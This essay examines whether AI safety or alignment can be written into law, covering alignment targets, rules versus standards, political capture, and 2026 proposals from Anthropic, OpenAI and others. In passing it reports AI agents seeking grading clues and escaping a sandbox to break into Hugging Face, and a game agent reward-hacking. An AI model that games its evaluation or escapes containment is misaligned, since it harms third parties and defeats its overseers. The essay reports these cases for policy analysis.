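# Can AI safety and alignment be a legal standard? Specification, verification and the risk of political use

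## What it means to make safety or alignment a legal requirement

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is older law on privacy, discrimination or faulty products, which courts and agencies now apply to software that learns from data. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, lawmakers have also heard calls to require developers to show that an AI model (the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT) is "safe" or "aligned". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals people intend, though researchers disagree about whose intentions should count.

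Critics of such a duty argue that nobody can write "alignment with human welfare" into law precisely enough to check, and that whoever holds power would use the rule to reward friends and punish opponents. Either objection could be right without the other. Police can measure a car's speed accurately and still stop only the drivers whose political bumper stickers they dislike, and a law that nobody can check may go unused for decades.

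Events in 2026 made the argument urgent. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to call for binding rules on the most capable models. He cited the cyber risks that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had revealed. By September, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, members of Congress were weighing several rival bills, according to a report that month in the Hindustan Times. The US Department of War had meanwhile declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel called this dispute a warning shot.

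### A one-line statute

Suppose a legislature passed this law: "No model may be deployed unless it is aligned with human welfare." A company trying to obey it would need to know whose welfare counts, over what period, and how much misalignment is too much, since any widely used model will answer some of its millions of requests badly. The legislature would also need to define "deployed." The Hindustan Times reported that California's law on reporting AI safety incidents did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents.

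The company would also want to know who decides whether it has complied (itself, an agency before release, or a court after someone sues), what evidence they will accept, and what happens if it fails. The answers depend on one another. An agency that can stop a release must rely on tests because the public hasn't used the product yet, whereas a court that awards damages can examine an actual injury. The looser the definition, the more it matters whether an agency or a court applies it, because a mistaken ban keeps the product from everyone who wanted it, while a mistaken award costs the company money.

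### Aligned with whom

People commonly use "alignment" to mean that a model is aligned with its developer's intent, with its user's intent, or with human welfare. These can conflict on a single request.

Suppose a government blocks foreign news sites, and a user there asks an AI assistant how to get around the block. The developer is allowed to sell the assistant in that country only if it gives no such help, and has trained it to refuse. A model aligned with the developer's intent would refuse, while one aligned with the user's intent would explain how to set up an encrypted connection. Human welfare is harder to apply as a standard, because the answer depends on the value of uncensored news, the chance that the police will trace the user, and what happens to everyone else in the country if the company loses its permission to operate. An official of that government would also argue that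 the block itself protects public welfare. Because the one-line statute makes welfare the test, whoever enforces it would settle this dispute.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) draws finer distinctions between possible targets for alignment and shows why no simple target is adequate. Literal instructions fail because machines satisfy them in unwanted ways. For example, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people sometimes intend harm, or intend something foolish because they lack information. An AI system that inferred preferences from behaviour would also pick up people's addictions and malice, as well as the low expectations of those long used to deprivation. Aligning the system with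 what people would want if they were rational and informed would remove some errors, but people could still want to harm others.

That leads Gabriel to well-being, the target closest to the statute's wording. He thinks people disagree fairly little about its core, since most would include health, security, shelter, education and some control over one's own life. This supports the case for legislating on welfare. But he also finds well-being incomplete, because it does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether future generations and animals count. A national law would face those trade-offs immediately. Gabriel's last candidate, moral values, can include justice and rights, but it raises the question of who may choose the values. He advises looking for fair ways to choose principles rather than for the true principles, which would make much depend on the standing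 of the body that applies the law rather than on the law's text.

Engineers have mostly worked on an easier target, which is getting a system to do what its operator wants. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that alignment research usually takes this approach in the hope of averting the worst catastrophes, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that the field tends to assume a single human operator. Both consider this insufficient, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) urges policymakers to weigh the interests of users, developers and society together. If an agency asked technical experts to certify a model under the one-line statute, many of their methods would measure obedience to an operator rather than what the statute requires.

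### Safety is a different requirement

Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm from a system in its actual setting. It is broader than alignment, since a model that faithfully helps a criminal write malicious software is aligned with its user but unsafe for everyone else. Conversely, if a model refuses nearly every request, it will hurt few people but serve neither its developer nor its users. Gabriel makes the related point that AI could be safe and reliable while remaining far from what people want. Safety also depends on the setting, so the same model may be harmless as a writing aid and dangerous when a hospital lets it set drug doses.

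*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that two American texts have already given "safety" incompatible meanings, although the word is familiar to lawyers from cars and medicines and so looks easier to legislate than "alignment". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety failures and looked at systems in normal use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt chiefly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications would go against the Blueprint but be largely outside the scope of SB 1047. Wang notes that a model could also satisfy the Blueprint and still cause the critical harm that the bill's drafters feared. Most of the dispute is over what counts as "unacceptable", because people who agree on how likely a harm is may still disagree on whether to tolerate it.

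### Rules and standards

"Drive under 100 km/h" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A lawmaker decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone must choose the right number in advance, while standards take more work to follow and apply, because every driver and every court must determine what care required on that road in that weather.

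A rule is therefore worth the effort of drafting when the same conduct recurs often. Only a few companies train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and each release differs from the last, so a legislature might reasonably prefer a standard. But Kaplow's analysis also gives a reason to prefer a rule: people follow the law more closely when they can easily find out, before acting, what it requires. Under the one-line statute, a developer would learn what "aligned" required only when an agency or court ruled on its finished model, and if the model was dangerous, the ruling might come after it had caused harm.

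A vague law can still work. "Reasonable care" works fairly well because courts have decided many cases about it and most people share an idea of how a careful driver behaves. An agency can also turn a standard into rules by publishing detailed criteria before anyone has to comply. Kaplow's later *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, since a rule can be crude and a standard can become intricate as decisions accumulate. Few such decisions exist for AI. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warned that turning terms such as "dangerous capabilities" or "fairness" into working requirements involves value judgements and is sometimes technically impossible.

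Drafters can make a legal standard more precise by narrowing its subject. One bill before the House of Representatives in September 2026 would let the commerce department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or at least $1bn in damage. Those thresholds are easy to apply to an accident that has happened, but applying them to a model that has not yet caused one means estimating a probability, which still takes judgement.

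### Design, outcome or process

Besides choosing how precise to be, a lawmaker must choose what to regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. The state can prescribe a design or technique. It can set an outcome standard, which specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces back to the Code of Hammurabi. Or it can impose a process duty, which requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan against them. Each approach has a different drawback, shown here with invented requirements for an AI developer.

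| Form | Example | Precision | Flexibility | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | Install a named filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens | High | Low: the firm must keep the filter even when a better one appears | Mostly with the person who writes the rule |
| Outcome standard | Keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event below a set figure | High on paper, but no better than the measurement | High | With whoever measures the risk |
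| Process duty | Identify hazards, write a plan, run tests, keep records | Moderate: inspectors can differ over what good management is | High | Split between the firm that plans and the official who reviews |

The one-line statute is a very loosely worded outcome standard. Coglianese and Lazer hold that outcome standards work when the government can measure the result at reasonable cost, and that prescribed designs work when firms are similar and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for process duties, with food safety as one example. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their own production where contamination could arise, set limits at those points, monitor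 them and keep records.

Frontier AI looks much like that case. Nobody can easily measure a model's effect on welfare, and although the leading developers resemble one another, their methods change too fast for a fixed design rule. However, Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government at least understands its objective in general terms. That assumption fits AI less well, because regulators' idea of a misaligned model is not as settled as their idea of a poisoned customer.

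Process duties also create an incentive problem, which the paper sets out in a small model. Let *C* be a firm's cost of making a plan, *M* its gain or loss from carrying the plan out, and E(*M*) the gain it expects before planning. Without regulation, a firm plans only if E(*M*) − *C* is positive, and carries out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. If the first is negative but the second is positive, the state need only require planning. Massachusetts made heavy users of toxic chemicals write reduction plans without obliging them to follow the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The paper argues that both quantities are more often negative, so the state must enforce both planning and execution. If it enforces only execution, firms have a reason to plan less and to hide any costly remedy they find. An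 AI developer whose only legal duty was to follow its own safety plan would likewise have a reason to promise very little.

### Capture and political use

Whichever form a legislature picks, someone will have discretion in applying it, and that discretion can be abused in two ways. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it regulates. Political use means using a regulatory power to reward allies, punish opponents or steer opinion instead of for the rule's stated purpose. Under the one-line statute, an agency captured by industry might define alignment as passing the largest developer's own test, which no smaller rival could afford. An agency under political control might declare a model misaligned after it gave an unflattering answer about the president.

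Writers on AI worry about the power of both companies and governments. Stanford HAI warned that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies, and that legislators already rely on the firms they would regulate for information. Amodei cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the character of a state, and thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely hold advanced AI without checks. Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, fears the government more because it controls the permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law and holds contracts with the companies that supply AI developers with chips.

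The remedies for political use and industry influence can work against each other. Distance from elected politicians protects an agency from political use, but an agency with little political oversight and little expertise of its own may depend on industry for knowledge and support. Close supervision by a president or a legislature can break that dependence, but it also makes political use easier.

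### Three positions

Opponents of alignment rules argue that the central terms have no agreed meaning, so whoever enforces the law will decide what they mean. Patel thinks it is very dangerous for a government to dictate the values of AI systems, and warns that a future leader could use a vague safety law against companies that resist him.

Defenders of narrow standards would drop "human welfare" and have qualified outsiders test the largest models for a short list of dangers. In Amodei's proposal, these are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, under safeguards against political favouritism.

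A third group would regulate the uses and harms of AI and leave the models largely alone. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) applies this approach to the military, arguing that if the public finds mass surveillance by AI unacceptable, legislators should restrict the surveillance.

People can hold more than one of these views, and Patel himself favours rules against particular destructive uses. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. Amodei's scheme needs evaluators who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one before release, and if no test can do this, the scheme fails even if the evaluators are honest. Patel's warning is based on how governments have used comparable powers, and it is much weaker if courts and independent auditors can hold an agency to its short list. Regulating uses avoids the need to define a good model, but it relies on catching a harmful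 use in time, which is more plausible for a biased hiring tool than for an engineered pathogen. Existing laws offer some evidence on each point, since their drafters had to decide what to define, what to measure and whom to trust with the result.

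## The case that alignment rules would become political instruments

In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if researchers learned to make AI systems reliably follow somebody's intentions, governments and companies would have extremely obedient workers. He expects AI systems to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police. Whether their obedience is good depends on whose orders they follow, so Patel thinks "to whom?" may be the most important question about alignment. He suspects that AI companies avoid it because they would rather not advertise how much they control.

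Each company currently decides what values its own models should have and when they should defer to the user, the company, the law or their own sense of right and wrong. It sets this out in a document that Patel calls a constitution. A law that required alignment would give officials part of that choice.

Patel objects that the vocabulary of AI risk would let those officials choose whatever suited them. He lists "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" (roughly, that a system acts outside human control), and imagines how a government might apply them. If a model produced answers calling the administration's tariffs misguided, officials could label it manipulative and block its release. If a model refused to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. They could also ban any model that would refuse to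 help prosecute the government's political enemies, arguing that a model with its own moral limits is an autonomy risk.

In the tariff and surveillance cases, the officials would be twisting the words. The autonomy case is harder because many safety researchers would agree that a model which disobeys its operators on moral grounds is dangerous. Patel admires Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and broke protocol by not reporting it, and he wants AI systems to be able to refuse in the same way. But he accepts that some people will call this misalignment rather than virtue. A regulator could therefore ban such models in good faith and still give a would-be despot the obedient workforce.

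Patel supports these imaginary cases with real ones. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency took this to cover every phone record in America, since some might prove useful one day, and collected them for years with a secret court's approval. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 power meant to keep components from China's Huawei out of military hardware, and with a 1950 law meant to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel argues that if officials can do this with laws that have nothing to do with AI, nobody should give them one written for AI.

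Patel thinks some regulation of AI is inevitable. He grants that it could help, because safeguards slow down the company that adopts them, which gives each company a reason to wait for its rivals. But he admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that a future leader would not be tempted to seize. He would prefer to ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person carried them out. He would also add laws against government use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship, and let companies compete with different constitutions so that customers could choose among them. His model is the industrial revolution, when free societies restricted particular weapons without putting every factory under state control.

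All of this assumes that many companies will be able to build powerful AI. Patel agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, it should not be a private company.

### Powers without criteria, and evaluators with access

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in October 2026 to powers that the US government was already using. Developers had taken on several sets of commitments by then, but nobody had settled which agency would judge whether a company had kept them or what would count as a breach. The executive could declare a model unfit for release without publishing criteria, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Cato added that a company cannot get a court to review a decision that the government does not have to explain.

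Cato's main evidence is a remark by Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence. Michael said the government would probably again impose export controls, which it had already used against one leading developer, on a company that did not "cooperate". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Michael was also the Pentagon official who reopened Anthropic's contract. Cato thinks the remark could amount to jawboning, which is informal government pressure backed by the threat of official action. Companies would sign "voluntary" agreements because they feared unspecified penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, also intended to act against AI companies whose models showed ideological bias that it judged deceptive. Cato warns that this administration or any later one could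 punish a company for models it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation.

Cato supports guardrails against the risks of frontier AI and considers limits on the government's role equally urgent. Unlike Patel, who worries about how officials would use an AI statute, Cato is describing what they can do without one, so its complaint suggests a need for more law.

Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, extends this suspicion to private evaluators. He attacks a plan that Amodei published in September 2026, under which AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned. Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against internet regulators around the world, thinks social media has already tried something similar. His example is the Global Alliance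 for Responsible Media, which was founded in 2019 and wrote guidelines to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. According to the House Judiciary Committee, it worked with regulators to press Twitter over moderation, including over "silencing President Trump", and to arrange boycotts if the platform refused. It disbanded in 2024. Byrne sees no reason to expect better from evaluators who also have access to a company's internal systems.

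Amodei had cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Byrne answers that nobody has a constitutional right to commit accounting fraud, while American law generally protects writing software as a form of expression. Lawyers dispute how far that protection reaches. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that a model's answers do not communicate the thoughts of its user or its creator.

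Byrne's comparison with social media is most relevant when evaluators assess alignment, because they may have to judge what a model ought to say and refuse. They have little opportunity to enforce a political opinion when they check whether a company kept its test agents inside a sealed network. Byrne's account of the history of content moderation, however, comes from a Republican-controlled committee, and Republicans were a party to that dispute.

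### The argument in 2023

The investor Marc Andreessen had drawn the same comparison in June 2023, in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. Advocates of alignment said AI should match human values, and Andreessen asked whose values. He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to suppress content, and accepted that any platform must restrict some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a system for removing the worst content exists, he argued, agencies and pressure groups demand that it remove ever more. He called this slippery slope "an inevitability". He thought the fight over AI would matter far more than the one over social media, because AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

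Andreessen's evidence for the slippery slope came from social media, so his claim about AI was a forecast. He also saw little danger from AI to weigh against the danger of censorship, since he considered the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error".

Later proponents of the argument take the danger from AI more seriously. In the discussion beneath Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the strictest proposed regulation had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at alignment. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that Ball, another prominent sceptic of regulation, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat.

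The suspected censors have also changed. Andreessen meant American coastal elites who wanted stricter codes on hate speech and misinformation, while Patel and Cato were writing about a Republican administration. This makes the argument harder to dismiss as a cover for one party's interests.

In 2026 Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now objected to it. Wiblin (2026) replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that what matters is how and why a government gets involved. People can support a fire chief's power to close streets for public safety and still object when he closes them at random and demands bribes to let people pass. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not Patel's view that voters should consider how a power could be abused before they grant it.

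### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in steps, but their shared case comes to this:

1. People do not agree on what "aligned", "safe" or "catastrophic risk" means.
2. The officials who apply a rule written in those terms will therefore decide what it requires.
3. Officials have political interests, and elections replace them with officials who have different ones.
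4. AI systems speak to people and carry out orders, so control over them is a large prize.
5. The harm to expect from abuse of the rule is therefore greater than the harm the rule would prevent.

Premises 1 to 4 are mainly empirical. Researchers could test premise 1 by giving several judges the same rule and the same model and counting how often they agree. The judges would probably agree much less often about "human welfare" than about whether an accident killed more than 50 people. Premise 2 depends on institutions as well as wording, since court decisions or published criteria can narrow a loose term.

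Premise 3 needs little defence, and officials' aims can change even without an election. When the US government's AI safety institute changed its name in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts how, less than a year later, the same administration was alarmed about what new models could do. The change may have been an honest response to evidence, but a developer would still have faced two very different readings of "safe" within a year.

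Patel supports premise 4 by estimating the cost of having AI monitor America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras. If a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images), and a million tokens cost ten cents, monitoring costs about $315 a year per camera, or about $30bn for the whole country. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would bring the total to $300m within two years. Ball similarly told Mounk that the government can already buy data about Americans and analyse it legally, and that the expense of human analysts had protected most people.

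The camera example only partly supports the premise, because Patel expects freely available models to be good enough for this kind of surveillance by 2028. A government could then carry it out without controlling any leading developer, so an alignment rule would add little to its surveillance power. The rule would do more to increase the government's influence over the answers people get from models about politics, though the value of that influence is harder to estimate.

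Premise 5 rests on both facts and values. Let *a* be the amount by which a rule raises the probability of serious political abuse, and *A* the harm that such abuse would do. Let *c* be the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. The conclusion holds only if

*a* × *A* > *c* × *C*.

*a* and *c* are matters of fact, though nobody can measure them well. But the relative size of *A* and *C* depends on what a person values. One commenter in the Tabarrok discussion thought human extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state. Another, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause in AI development, partly because he expected advanced AI to make totalitarianism more likely. On his view, a rule that slows AI down might make *a* negative.

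People who share the same values can still disagree about a rule because they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rule would remove a tenth of that risk but add three percentage points to the risk of an equally bad tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% would expect the rule to remove eight points of risk and add three, and so has reason to support it, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect the rule to remove one point and add three, and has reason to oppose it. Ngo noted this split in 2024, writing that strict regulation might mean people with estimates like these were no longer natural allies.

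### Whether vagueness causes the abuse

Patel compares giving a power-hungry leader vague terms to giving him a loaded bazooka. But an official willing to exceed his powers doesn't need a vague law, and some of Patel's own examples involve laws with fairly clear limits. The supply-chain power the Pentagon used against Anthropic covers only work on government contracts, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, yet the defence secretary announced that military suppliers could do no business with Anthropic at all.

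Vague rules are easier to abuse. A judge or journalist can show that an official has overstepped a clear limit, but has almost nothing to point to when the standard is "aligned with human welfare". A company that cannot tell what would satisfy the official may remove an awkward answer before anyone complains. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The phone records programme relied on a loose reading of "relevant", and it lasted for years partly because the public did not know about that reading and could not contest it. Published reasons and a right of appeal, which Cato finds missing from AI policy, would have made the programme harder to sustain even if Congress had never changed the word.

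The same vagueness has different effects in different laws. Patel wants a law against mass surveillance by the government, although he says no government will call its own actions mass surveillance. In a post that Stratechery quotes, Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, made a similar complaint about the limits in Anthropic's contract, asking who decides what is "autonomous" or "defensive". If officials read a ban on surveillance too narrowly, the public loses protection but the government gains no power it lacked before, whereas reading a power to license AI models too broadly gives the government new power. Premise 1 is therefore a stronger objection to laws that empower officials than to laws that restrain them, which helps explain how Patel can object to one vague law and ask for another.

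### Rules that leave officials little to decide

A reporting duty gives an official much less to decide than a licence does. In the Tabarrok discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, proposed that companies publish what their internal systems can do, the goals and limits they had tried to give those systems, and their grounds for thinking they had succeeded. He argued that such reports would prevent anyone from developing human-level AI in secret, and that some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. A government could still use a published list of a model's values as a pretext for a dispute with its maker, but it would need some other power to punish the company.

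How much a rule restricts companies is separate from how much discretion it gives officials. Kokotajlo found a complete pause appealing because it was simple, and companies would find it harder to bend than an elaborate scheme of tests and safeguards. A pause would cost developers far more than licensing would, but it would give officials fewer chances to favour a friend. Licensing requires a judgement about each applicant, and in the United States it also faces significant constitutional constraints, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. The risk of political use is therefore an argument against rules that let officials decide case by case, on grounds that outsiders cannot check, rather than against regulation in general.

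However, *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that governments need discretion most when events are moving fast and nobody knows what comes next, and that it is unwise to write a comprehensive statute while what it regulates is still changing. LawAI, a research organisation, wants governments to avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the legal authorities they may need later. Anyone who follows Patel in refusing to create such authorities must accept the risk of an emergency that no existing ban covers.

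### Power without an AI statute

Governments have a great deal of power over AI companies even without AI laws. Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that AI policy so far has consisted of the executive branch using its power forcefully while Congress is unable to act. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that if AI comes to matter as much as nuclear weapons, no state will let a private company decide how the military may use it, and a company that insists on deciding should expect the state to destroy it or remove its leader. He would rather trust an elected president and Congress than an unelected company executive, and he wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with surveillance.

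Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting how powerful states behave to accepting that behavior. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's conduct, since a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry instead of punishing one company over a contract. This is a fair criticism of Thompson, but Patel still faces a practical problem. If a president can already cripple a developer with export controls, contracts and permits, refusing to pass an AI law does not keep politics out of AI.

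Patel answers that a government that abuses old laws will do worse with one aimed directly at what it most wants to control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* applies the same reasoning to existing powers. It suggests repealing the supply-chain law, no matter how useful it is against Huawei, because the government has shown it cannot use the law responsibly. That position is at least consistent, but repeal would give up real protection against foreign suppliers.

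Existing powers weaken premise 5, because *a* counts only the abuse that a new rule would add. A licensing power would still add some, because it would give officials a say over every new model before its release, whereas export controls and lost contracts punish a company after a quarrel. An AI statute could also reduce abuse, but only if it replaced some of the executive's improvised powers or bound them to the kind of criteria, reasons and appeals that Cato finds missing. Otherwise, a new regulator would give a president who wanted to punish an AI company one more way to do it.

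## The case for narrow standards that can be checked

A statute could set criteria, require reasons for decisions and allow appeals without defining an aligned model. Defenders of narrow standards want to regulate AI the way an electrical code regulates houses. The code specifies the wiring and the circuit breakers, and an inspector can check both without deciding what makes a good home. An inspector who dislikes the owner's politics still has to find a faulty wire to fail the house. Similarly, a law that requires developers to protect their models from theft, or to report when an AI agent breaks into somebody's network, doesn't specify whose values the model should follow.

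People who disagree about human welfare mostly agree that nobody should get help making a biological weapon. A narrow rule can also work while alignment remains unsolved. If OpenAI had kept its agents off the open internet in the summer of 2026, they could not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do.

### What the proposals would require

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write rules that would target them, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

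Anthropic (2026) published a framework for such a law alongside Amodei's essay. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for the four dangers on Amodei's list, publish the results, issue a risk report every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. An agency could fine a developer that broke the rules or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

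The framework also includes ways to stop the agency from abusing these powers. The agency might have to sue, though in an emergency it could issue temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. It might also be allowed to act only on listed violations, never on its own view of the risk. The list covers missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Nothing on the list would let officials act because they disliked a model's answers about tariffs, as in Patel's example. But the agency would judge whether evaluators are qualified, so officials who disliked a favourable evaluation could still challenge the evaluator's qualifications.

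A law about releases would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) recounts that the agents searched online for the answers and then for clues about how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody was monitoring them, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they escaped the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold them. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. These might specify how to isolate agents, who must watch them and when to stop an experiment.

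Such protocols would give officials little say over a model's opinions. However, MacCarthy and Beier doubt that even the best sandbox would contain a sufficiently powerful model, which suggests postponing some experiments. An official who can postpone research has more power than one who checks network settings. Like Patel, MacCarthy and Beier also doubt that a company will slow down while its rivals continue. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged companies to hold back capabilities until they had adequate controls. The news agency ANI reported that month that the essay proposed industry coordination, global cooperation and the outside evaluators that Byrne attacks.

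OpenAI took a similar position in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes the company's case for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to a handful of well-resourced developers. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely set their own rules. This argument addresses fears about the companies but does much less to address fears about the government, since Lehane proposes nothing like Anthropic's list of violations.

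Lehane would also require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, which he defines as pursuing an objective in ways that violate "human intent or established boundaries". An inspector can check whether an agent left its permitted network, but whether it violated human intent depends on whose intent counts. The reference to intent would therefore bring back the problem that narrow standards are meant to avoid.

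In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) set out how LawAI would prepare governments to regulate while asking little of companies for now. Companies would report to the government, publish what they safely can, and later submit to audits. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. The burden could be very small, as Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

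To guard against abuse, they choose powers that help a government protect people without equally helping it threaten them. An agency that is good at testing models for dangerous abilities would be hard to turn against the president's critics. They leave out wider emergency powers for the same reason, citing the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic. They also rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, though the White House is little protection when the president abuses the power.

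### From security tests to risk limits

These proposals mix requirements that an outsider can check easily with others that are much harder to check. The table starts with the easiest. Several of its sample clauses borrow from Anthropic and OpenAI. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, so a thief who copies them has the model.

| Target | Sample clause | Evidence a regulator would ask for | How to comply without becoming safer |
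|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | A developer shall restrict access to its model weights and have outside testers try to steal them every year. | Access logs, the testers' findings, proof of repairs | Guard the weights well but let test agents reach the internet |
| Incident reports | A developer shall notify the agency within 15 days of discovering that its model entered another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not the model is on sale. | Logs, staff messages, the victim's account | Monitor less, and so discover less |
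| Truthful claims | A developer shall not knowingly publish a false or misleading statement about its safety tests. | The statement, internal records, staff testimony | Publish only vague statements |
| Capability threshold | If a model completes half of the agency's cyberattack exercises unaided, the developer shall offer it only to vetted customers. | Test scores that an outsider can reproduce | Give the model poor tools or too little time during the test |
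| Audited controls | An independent auditor shall confirm each year that the developer's safeguards exist and work as described. | The audit report, sampled records, the auditor's own tests | Keep the safeguards that are easy to document and neglect the rest |
| Safety case | Before release, a developer shall submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for its stated use. | The argument, its data, reviewers' objections | Decide to release the model, then write the argument |
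| Risk limit | No model shall add more than one in a million to the yearly chance of an event that kills over 50 people. | A probability estimate and its assumptions | Adjust the assumptions until the estimate is low enough |

For the first three, an inspector examines things that have already happened, namely whether testers stole the weights, whether a published claim matches the company's records, and how the model scored on a capability test. A low capability score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The last two depend on predictions about how people will use a model and what it will do.

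Meeting the requirements that are easiest to check shows the least about whether a model is dangerous. A company could guard a model perfectly and describe it honestly, and the model could still help somebody make a weapon. Modest requirements have also been easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the ones that became law resembled what companies already did. Such a law may stop a careless company from falling below common practice, but it will not change much at the companies whose practice it copies.

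A duty to be truthful is more useful than its place in the table suggests. A regulator may not know whether a model's true risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, but it can find out whether the company published one figure while its own staff believed another. Anthropic proposes that developers certify every year that they have followed their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further and argues for serious criminal penalties as well as civil ones for material non-compliance.

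Companies could respond by promising less or writing more vaguely. Anthropic's framework therefore sets minimum contents for each report. It also says that someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion to someone with all the company's information. An evaluator who had seen the full version would publish a view on whether the report met that test. This would make evasion easier to spot, though evaluators could still disagree about how much detail is enough.

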